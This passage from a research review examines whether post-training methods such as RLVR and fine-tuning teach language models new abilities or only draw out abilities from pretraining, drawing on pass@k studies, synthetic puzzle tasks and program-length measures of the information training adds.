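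Even those results depend on how many attempts are counted. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 went from 21.1% at 64 attempts to 40.0% at 256, and was still rising quickly. Yue and colleagues gave the same base model up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found that it solved 23 of the 30 (77%), well above the 52.2% that the curriculum model reached with 256. The two set-ups differ, but many of the problems that only the curriculum model seemed able to solve may be ones the base model solves about once in 500 attempts. Cai and colleagues themselves note that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

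Ordinary RLVR also had inconsistent effects. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24.4 points but lowered Llama's on MATH500 by 18.2 points. These results suggest that RLVR neither always narrows nor always widens the range of problems a model can solve.

### The sizes of the models

The fine-tuning studies in this section used models with up to 70 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning studies used smaller models. Yue and colleagues used language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion, and NVIDIA used 1.5 billion, as did Du and colleagues.

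None of these studies compares a closed frontier model with its own base model. Only the developers could make that comparison, because it requires drawing hundreds of answers per problem from the base model, and companies generally give users access only to the finished product. Their training runs may be far longer and more varied than the 450 steps on 2,000 problems that produced the falling pass@256 curve, so results from small open models are a poor guide to what the comparison would show.

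## Teaching models what pretraining did not contain

When a model improves at competition mathematics, outsiders can rarely check what its pretraining already contained. Some researchers have therefore tested models on material almost certainly absent from pretraining, such as news of events that happened afterward or puzzles in a newly invented notation.

### A hundred news events

Raghavendra and colleagues built a dataset called Facts100 from 100 news events after March 2023, when the training data of the base model Llama-3-8B ends. They wrote two questions about each event. For example, Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question is which artist had the most streamed song on Spotify that year. The two-step question is who that artist's father is, so the model has to combine the news with a fact it probably learned in pretraining.

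They tested the base model and a copy first fine-tuned to answer two-step questions about older facts. They supplied the news either by fine-tuning the model on the direct questions and their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| Model and question | No news | News by fine-tuning | News in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base model, two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
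| Fine-tuned copy, direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned copy, two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The direct scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence, because the model had trained on those questions. It had not trained on the two-step questions, and the base model's score on them tripled after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts that a model uses to answer other questions, which refutes the strict claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining.

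The fine-tuned copy answered 32% of the direct questions before it had seen any of the news. Some answers must be guessable from older knowledge, so the gains are more informative than the final scores. On two-step questions, fine-tuning on the news added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the copy, while putting the news in the prompt added 22 and 44 points, respectively. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that post-training on reasoning helps a model both learn new facts and use them. Their results support the claim about using facts better than the claim about learning them, although with 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

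The form of the new text also mattered. When the researchers trained the base model on the bare events, as if continuing its pretraining, its two-step score rose only from 12% to 16%.

### What new facts cost

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly a model learns unknown facts and what happens to the facts it already knows. They gave PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, 170 attempts at each question, using ten prompts with worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if every attempt failed. By this test, which is close to pass@170, the model did not know 36% of the facts in their question set.

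They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of examples with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it could reproduce all the examples.

By then it had become worse at other questions. The clearest case is the model that they trained only on unknown facts. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly with greedy decoding, its accuracy was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. None of those questions appeared in its training set. Gekhman and colleagues treat wrong answers of this kind as hallucinations, and across all their training sets they summarise the effect as

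$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ is the share of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned to reproduce, and $U$ is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. The pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of question absent from the training data. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to state answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related research which found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

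Replacing the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" removed most of the damage. When the model knew half the answers in the training set, even after 50 passes it was still right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer. But it answered only 55.6% of all questions, so it got about 34% of them right, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on the real answers.

Gekhman and colleagues agree with the 2023 hypothesis that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but they think fine-tuning teaches more than style. In their study, a model fine-tuned on facts it sometimes got right correctly answered 69.9% of questions about other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning on facts it always got right. A defender of the hypothesis could call this elicitation, since the model already partly knew the facts. The study covers only one model and short factual answers. Its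 results are compatible with Facts100, because a model can learn a hundred new facts even if fine-tuning is a slow and risky way to teach them.

### What a right-or-wrong reward cannot supply

In these experiments the training text contained the new fact, but under RLVR the model would have to come up with the singer's name itself. It might guess a famous singer within a few attempts, but it will hardly ever guess a ten-digit number or a long chain of correct steps.

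Suppose a training set has 2,000 problems and the model attempts each one eight times per pass, for a total of 16,000 attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the expected number of successes is 0.016 per pass, or about one every 62 passes. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues made about 29 passes, so it would have had a 37% chance of seeing even one success.

A single success would not change much either. Suppose a correct solution needs six particular choices and the model makes each one 10% of the time, which gives the one-in-a-million chance. If one round of training raised the probability of each choice from 10% to 12% on every problem, the chance of a full solution would rise to three in a million, and the next success would still be about 20 passes away.

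One way around this is to have a stronger model write some of the solutions, as Cai and colleagues did in their curriculum, but then the new ability may come from the stronger model. The other way relies on the model using the same weights for every problem, so that training on one problem changes its chances of solving the rest. Suppose half the training set is made up of easier problems that need only two choices of the same kind. The table gives the expected number of successes per pass, with 8,000 attempts at each half.

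| Chance of making each choice | Successes on easier problems | Successes on harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 0.008 |
| 30% | 720 | 6 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 125 |
| 90% | 6,480 | 4,252 |

At first, the model finds solutions to reinforce only on the easier problems. Once training on these has made each correct choice about three times as likely, the model begins to solve the harder problems too. A solution that the starting model would have needed a million attempts to find then becomes an ordinary training example, though no one has shown the model how to write it.

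This works only if the easier problems require the same choices. Training can also reinforce wrong choices. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves for a simplified model that RLVR can settle permanently on a poor method when the starting model rarely picks the right step and a wrong step sometimes reaches the right answer.

### Finding a path through a graph

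Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the idea on a search problem. The prompt lists the connections of a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, leading out from a centre. The model has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. The researchers chose this task partly because it needs almost no world knowledge.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never earned a reward during training with a variant of GRPO. It also earned none with three other methods designed for tasks with rare rewards. Two of these methods assign credit to individual steps by checking whether the model can finish the problem from there. The model never could, so every step got the same credit.

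The researchers then mixed in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. With the same right-or-wrong reward, it learned to solve about 85% of the large graphs too. A copy trained only on the small graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, so most of the new ability came from training on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

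Two other sets of easy graphs did not help, because the model mastered them but failed on the large graphs. After training with graphs that had only two branches, it often explored two branches of a large graph and then committed to an answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack.

### A puzzle game in a new notation

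In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) also measured how often the starting model succeeded. They built DELTA, a benchmark of generated programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The game's original solutions survive only as images on old websites. The researchers invented a text notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model can have seen either in pretraining.

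A factory's working parts are pullers, which remove a colour from the front of the tape and route the robot according to that colour, and painters, which add a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. After 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, using three different rewards:

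- With a reward only for factories that passed every test case, the model made no progress.
- With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 0.01% of its factories passed every test.
- With the partial reward as a warm-up, followed by the all-or-nothing reward, it stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

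The last model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden success after long training without visible progress. A model can learn during this plateau even though almost every attempt fails. Each step consisted of 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce a working factory about every 13 steps, and each success makes the next slightly more likely. The researchers saw the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters.

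Partial credit gives the model more information than a right-or-wrong reward, because it distinguishes a factory that passes most tests from one that passes none. But the model still had to write every working factory itself.

The warm-up did not work on PREPEND, a harder family, where the partial score rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with easier puzzles. Practice on a family about matching patterns prepared the model for HAS, but practice on an equally difficult family about reading colours as binary numbers did not, much as with the graphs.

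This is a new ability by the standard of Yue and colleagues, who count a problem as solvable if the model solves it within 128 to 1,024 samples. It may still have been present but very rare before training, since a model that solved a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts on average would have a 28% chance of failing all 12,800. The starting model had also been through post-training, so the result is about what reinforcement learning can add to an instruction-tuned model, not to a base model. Recognising a pattern one symbol at a time is also textbook computer science that was very likely in the pretraining data, so the model may have learned to carry out a familiar method in an unfamiliar notation.

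### Models with known pretraining data

For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained their own models so that they would know what the pretraining data contained. (This is Xiang Yue, not the lead author of the paper on the limits of RLVR.) The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on ten billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that needed between 2 and 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

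On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Those training problems were slightly too long for the pretrained model, though it could still solve some of them in 128 attempts. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost always failed to solve.

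The researchers think much of the disagreement about RLVR comes from differences in the tasks studied. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming so well that RLVR can add little at large $k$, whereas synthetic tasks leave room for improvement.

In another experiment, they varied how much of the pretraining text used a second story setting, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. Pretraining included only two-operation problems in that setting. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems of up to 20 operations in both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model did not learn to reason in it. With 1%, it learned to solve even the longest problems in that setting.

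### New combinations and new methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked for a method that the model had not seen. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and set two kinds of problem. In the first, the model applies a list of operations to a number, which suits working forwards through the list. In the second, it gets the result and has to find the starting number, which suits working backwards from the result.

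In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on short problems, one with forwards solutions, one with backwards solutions, and one with a mixture. They then trained each copy on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The model that had seen both methods learned when to use each, and reached at least 95% both on problems suited to working forwards and on those suited to working backwards. The forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% overall and the backwards-only model at about 50%, with essentially no improvement on problems that did not suit their method. Neither developed the missing method, though 500 to 1,000 training steps may be too few.

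Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion from a similar experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model separate functions for transforming strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, including in combinations it had never practised, whereas next-token training on the same data did not. They call this a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who also saw their models get better at chaining steps, class that as improvement of an existing method. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether a new combination of old skills counts as new than about what reinforcement learning does.

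Models cannot always combine skills they have learned. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. In DELTA's programs for simulating bouncing balls, however, training on separate skills such as gravity and moving walls raised success on unseen combinations from near zero to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can handle two skills by merging two pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect them. On both benchmarks, models solved almost none of the problems that called for a different kind of solution.

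### Whether it can and whether it usually does

If an ability means solving a problem within a stated number of attempts, one clear success refutes the claim that RLVR can never add an ability. HAS is such a success at 128 attempts, and the arithmetic models with known pretraining data provide further support. These experiments can't show how common such gains are, because the researchers chose the tasks, the rewards and the order of training to make them possible.

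Evidence from standard benchmarks suggests that reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count by Yue and colleagues, who found that the problems only the trained model could solve made up between 0% and 1% of AIME 2024 and MATH500, with up to 1,024 attempts. Sun and colleagues point out that benchmark averages can hide progress on the few problems a model initially never solves. They also suspect that ordinary training includes too little practice on such problems, since a hard problem may need hundreds of steps of concentrated practice and rarely comes up that often in a large mixed training set.

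## Measuring how much information later training adds

Pass@k measures whether a base model can solve a problem within a given number of attempts, but not how much information later training must add for the model to solve it reliably. Several groups have tried to measure that amount to give "superficial" a quantitative meaning.

### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how it relates tokens to one another. They tied this definition to one part of the model. A stack of layers turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and a final layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give every possible next token a score. The researchers froze the rest of the base model and trained only an adjustment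 to the final layer, $\Delta W$, so that the scores

$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

led to the same predictions as those of the chat version. Their training target was the chat model's own predictions, because new example answers might have brought in knowledge that the chat model lacked.

They count the patched model's gains over the base model as superficial, and the remaining gap to the chat model as deeper knowledge. The table gives their results for Llama-2. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and its column gives the share of answers with the worst possible harm rating.

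| Model | GSM8K | AdvBench, harmful | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, new final layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base, new final layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new final layer eliminated these harmful answers and reduced the score on a test of toxic language to zero. It supplied 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. It supplied less of the mathematics gain in other model families, about 25% for Mistral-7B and 38% for a small Qwen model.

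In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The Llama-2 base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The patched model calculated the three subtotals correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layout of an answer is superficial and that accurate calculation needs the deeper layers. But the new layout also led the model to use a better method, multiplying each price by its quantity.

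The safety result is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that refused every request would also get a perfect score on AdvBench. In a more informative experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B chat model on data known to undermine its safety training, which raised its share of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. A patch extracted from the original chat model brought the share back down to 8%, while the MMLU score fell only from 46.6% to 45.6%. Much of the refusal behaviour therefore seems separable from the model's other abilities.

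A change confined to one layer isn't necessarily small, however. The final layer of Llama-2-7B contains about 131 million numbers.

### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the addition by its length in bits, wherever in the model it takes effect. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. In their framework, a task $T$ is a supply of inputs, such as grade-school mathematics problems, together with a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

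$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

To reach 90% on GSM8K, such a program would have to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. It may be much shorter if it can use the weights $\theta$ of a trained model, which do not count towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

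The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. The definitions adapt Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string exactly, but here the program only has to give correct answers often enough.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks of practical interest are complex without a model, but that a relatively short program can bring a pretrained model to a relatively high score on them. The researchers found no principled way to decide what counts as short or high, so they report the scores for a range of program lengths.

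This version no longer depends on the words "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format", but it makes a different claim. The experiment with a hundred news events contradicted the strict claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining, but it is compatible with the restated hypothesis because a hundred short facts take up few bits.

### Turning data, weights and prompts into programs

Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, since that would require checking all possible programs. The researchers instead wrote programs of their own, and the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the complexity. They counted the Python script and the files it loads, but not standard software libraries. Each of the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis became a kind of program:

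- With training data, the program contains compressed examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- With adapter weights, the program contains the numbers of a trained add-on such as LoRA, usually at 16 bits each.
- With a prompt, the program contains compressed examples, in some cases with a description of the task as in URIAL, and puts them in front of every question.

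The model itself compresses the data and the prompts. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, one with 99% takes about 0.014 bits, and one with 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes very few bits.

The training set for GSM8K, extended from the benchmark's own training problems, has 395,000 examples and compresses to about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. This is roughly 75 bits per example, less than the size of five uncompressed tokens. Measuring compressed length avoids the weakness of counting examples, which ignores how much information each one contains.

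### What a few thousand bits can do

The researchers tested three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion), on GSM8K, IFEval and English-to-French translation. On their own, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score to 72.2%.

The script takes up most of that program (2,832 or 3,704 bits, depending on the method), so the examples account for at most about 1,500 bits. With 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the whole program has only 3.3 bits per problem, too few to store the answers. This is strong evidence that the ability to solve most of these problems was already in the weights.

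Longer programs added much less. A program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one image file, raised the score to 78.4%, and even the longest programs didn't improve much on that. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, all three models needed slightly more than $10^7$ bits to reach their best scores.

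Prompts tended to score best among the shortest programs, training data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. The three kinds of evidence therefore apply to different parts of one curve, which is an advance on treating them as unrelated.

The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. On GSM8K, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% with random weights. After pretraining, it reached 67.6% with a program of about $5 \times 10^6$ bits. SmolLM3's base model needed about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score of 58.4%. After post-training, SmolLM3's best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about $10^4$ bits made little difference to either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

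The gigabyte figure is probably far too high. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so the program is almost certainly a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. Such a program wouldn't need the base model. The fine-tuning data compress to about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training run should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. Post-training would still have shortened the program, but by a factor of thousands instead of millions.

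Two other features of the comparison make the effect of post-training look larger than it may be:

- The post-training data of both models included the training sets of GSM8K and IFEval. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain the result, and they added tests on translation and on a set of questions about logical inference for this reason.
- For most experiments, the base model is the version at the end of the first training stage, whereas the post-trained model has also been through mid-training. For SmolLM3, mid-training covered 3.2 trillion tokens, 40% as many as the first stage.

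All the program lengths are upper limits, and a better program might be much shorter. The researchers tried combining small amounts of data with a few trained parameters, but this did not improve on their curves. They also did not estimate how long a program would have to be without a model, because nobody knows how to find a short one. They therefore assume that these tasks are complex without a model, which is plausible for mathematics and translation.

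### Three earlier results on the new scale

Raghavendra and colleagues had treated the steady rise in scores with more examples as evidence against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes a target score. This is a good answer to the claim that performance has to level off early, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute, because a rising curve fits the restated version as well as a flat one does. Without a stated length and score, the restated hypothesis predicts little about any particular task.

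They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining only the output layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, and that there is no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a final layer can supply. They are right about length, because the 131 million numbers in Llama-2-7B's final layer would take up about $2 \times 10^9$ bits at 16 bits each, far more than a prompt that works better.

But the two groups measure different things. A prompt of a few hundred bits adds little information, yet it changes the activity of every layer. So although a new final layer cannot supply all of a chat model's mathematical ability, the missing part may still take little information to bring out.

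*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compressed the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. For each weight, it kept only whether fine-tuning had raised or lowered it, which takes one bit. It then moved every weight in a matrix by the same amount in its recorded direction, adjusting that amount to match the fine-tuned model's predictions. After compression, Llama-2-7B's chat version fell from 22.7% to 20.2% on GSM8K and from 6.56 to 6.47 on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the information from fine-tuning is highly redundant.

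Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that one bit per parameter is still a lot of information. For SmolLM3 it comes to $3 \times 10^9$ bits, a hundred times the size of their largest training set. This comparison implies that the one-bit result overstates the information that fine-tuning adds, although they write that the result understates it.

The objection is convincing for fine-tuning on a single task, but less so for a complete post-training process. SmolLM3's used 37.5 billion different tokens, and unless those compress to less than a tenth of a bit each, one bit per parameter is a shorter description than the tokens.

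### Thirteen parameters

The smallest updates so far come from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), the researchers replaced the usual LoRA add-on with a much smaller one. To each weight matrix $W$ in the model, they added

$$U\Sigma R V^{\top}, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the main directions of $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which all layers can share.

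Training 13 such numbers, or 208 bits, with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already store the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

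Their other figures make the headline result less impressive. In the set-up for their harder tests, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so much of the 15-point gain may come from presentation. The model had also already been instruction-tuned. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for that model and for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a specialised mathematics model.

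| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training 196 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model 87% of the gain from full training, but gave the mathematics model only 29%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and they tested only mathematics.

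They also offer a reason why reinforcement learning can work with so few parameters. A worked solution contains many details that don't matter, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them. In RLVR, the only outside information is the checker's verdict, which is at most one bit per attempt.

The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) recounts a similar estimate by John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines. Training on about 10,000 problems from MATH with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, while even the smallest ordinary LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* are consistent with this estimate: small LoRA add-ons did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

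The limit of one bit applies only when success and failure are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For a problem that the model solves in 0.5% of its attempts, that is about 0.05 bits. The problems that matter most to the dispute therefore provide the least information per attempt.

### A short program can take a long search

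A short program does not show that reinforcement learning only elicited an existing ability, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not the procedure that produced it.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, finding a correct answer takes about $1/p$ attempts on average, but specifying which attempt was correct takes only about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

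| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed to find a success | Bits needed to point to it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 8 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 13 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1 in $10^{39}$ | $10^{39}$ | 130 |

Making a correct answer a thousand times rarer adds only about ten bits to the information needed to specify it. Measured in bits, an answer that Yue and colleagues would find in 1,024 samples differs little from one that nobody could ever find by sampling. A program for a whole task has to work on new problems, so it needs a general method instead of a pointer to one answer. But a useful method may also be short and still very hard to find.

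Programs that learned Go from scratch are an extreme case. Such a program is short because it needs little more than the rules, a learning algorithm and instructions to keep playing against itself. By this measure, strong Go play therefore has low complexity even without a trained model. But the skill came from a huge amount of computation, which program length does not include, and not from the random weights at the start.

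Reinforcement learning on a language model can be a short program too. Wang and colleagues' run on a single training problem needs only that problem, its answer and a training script. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested no programs that use reinforcement learning, but their definition would allow them, however long the training took.

A research post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with only a small number of trainable parameters often worked poorly, because the reward gave too little guidance. The researchers therefore first trained a teacher with no limit on its parameters, then distilled it into a small add-on of the kind that Morris and colleagues designed. Distillation provided guidance at every token. The finished add-on takes up only a few kilobytes, although finding it required a full-sized model.

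Learning from rewards also takes a lot of computation per bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's weights have room for about three bits per token of its pretraining data, roughly enough to store everything the model could learn from that data. Under RLVR, an attempt of several thousand tokens gives the model at most one bit of outside information, so collecting a kilobyte (8,000 bits) of verdicts takes at least 8,000 attempts.

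Low task complexity is therefore evidence that the base model needs little outside information to do the task, but not that it could already do the task within a practical number of attempts.

### Reweighting and reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, with limited sampling, optimization and movement away from the base model. They call post-training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set. Whether the training is supervised or reinforcement learning doesn't determine which it is. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

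The argument starts from an objective borrowed from the physics of free energy. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the distribution of answers $q$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{F}_x(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[E(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model's distribution, and $E$ is an "energy" that is lower for better answers. In reinforcement learning the energy is the reward with its sign reversed, which makes this the RLHF objective in another form. The best distribution is

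$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on how good the answer is. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if one sets the energy to $-\beta\log(p_{\text{demo}}/p_0)$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the example answers. An answer that is more common among the examples than in the base model then has a low energy.

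With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the result for two penalty strengths.

| Chance before training | After training, $\beta = 0.2$ | After training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training can make a rare success almost certain without changing what the model can write, so a large benchmark gain is weak evidence that training created a new ability. But the table shows the ideal solution. Real training has to find the successes first, so a success rate of one in a million would in practice stay near zero.

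Li and Liu distinguish four cases according to how a behaviour relates to the base model:

- The base model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more stable. Much instruction following and formatting may be of this kind.
- The behaviour is rare but appears when the model makes many attempts. Training that amplifies it is still elicitation, and the evidence for this case is that the base model succeeds with a larger sampling budget.
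- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling rarely gets through. Reaching it takes a change in how the model generates its attempts, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for useful steps, or tools.
- The base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so neither method has anything to work with until new information arrives.

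They accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they credit the mechanisms that make new successes possible, not the reward alone. The factory puzzle results fit this view, since an all-or-nothing reward failed when used from the start but succeeded after a warm-up with partial credit.

The formula does less to separate the four cases than it appears to, because the boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the sampling budget. Li and Liu place that boundary where the base model's probability is zero and the energy becomes infinite, but they also point out that a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability. They concede that accessible support, the set of outputs the model can reach in practice, has no unique estimator. If a solution requires six choices that each have a 10% chance, the model finds it about once in a million attempts,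 so it is reachable with a budget of a few million attempts but not, in practice, with a much smaller one.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on small graphs taught a model to solve large ones on which it had never earned a reward, and the formula doesn't describe that kind of transfer. Some training runs also have no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the limit that $\beta$ imposes doesn't apply to them.

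When reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples, the advantage may come from finding rare successes rather than from how the model learns from them. Li and Liu recommend also comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers that a checker or a search has selected. If both methods then do equally well, the original advantage came from finding the successes.
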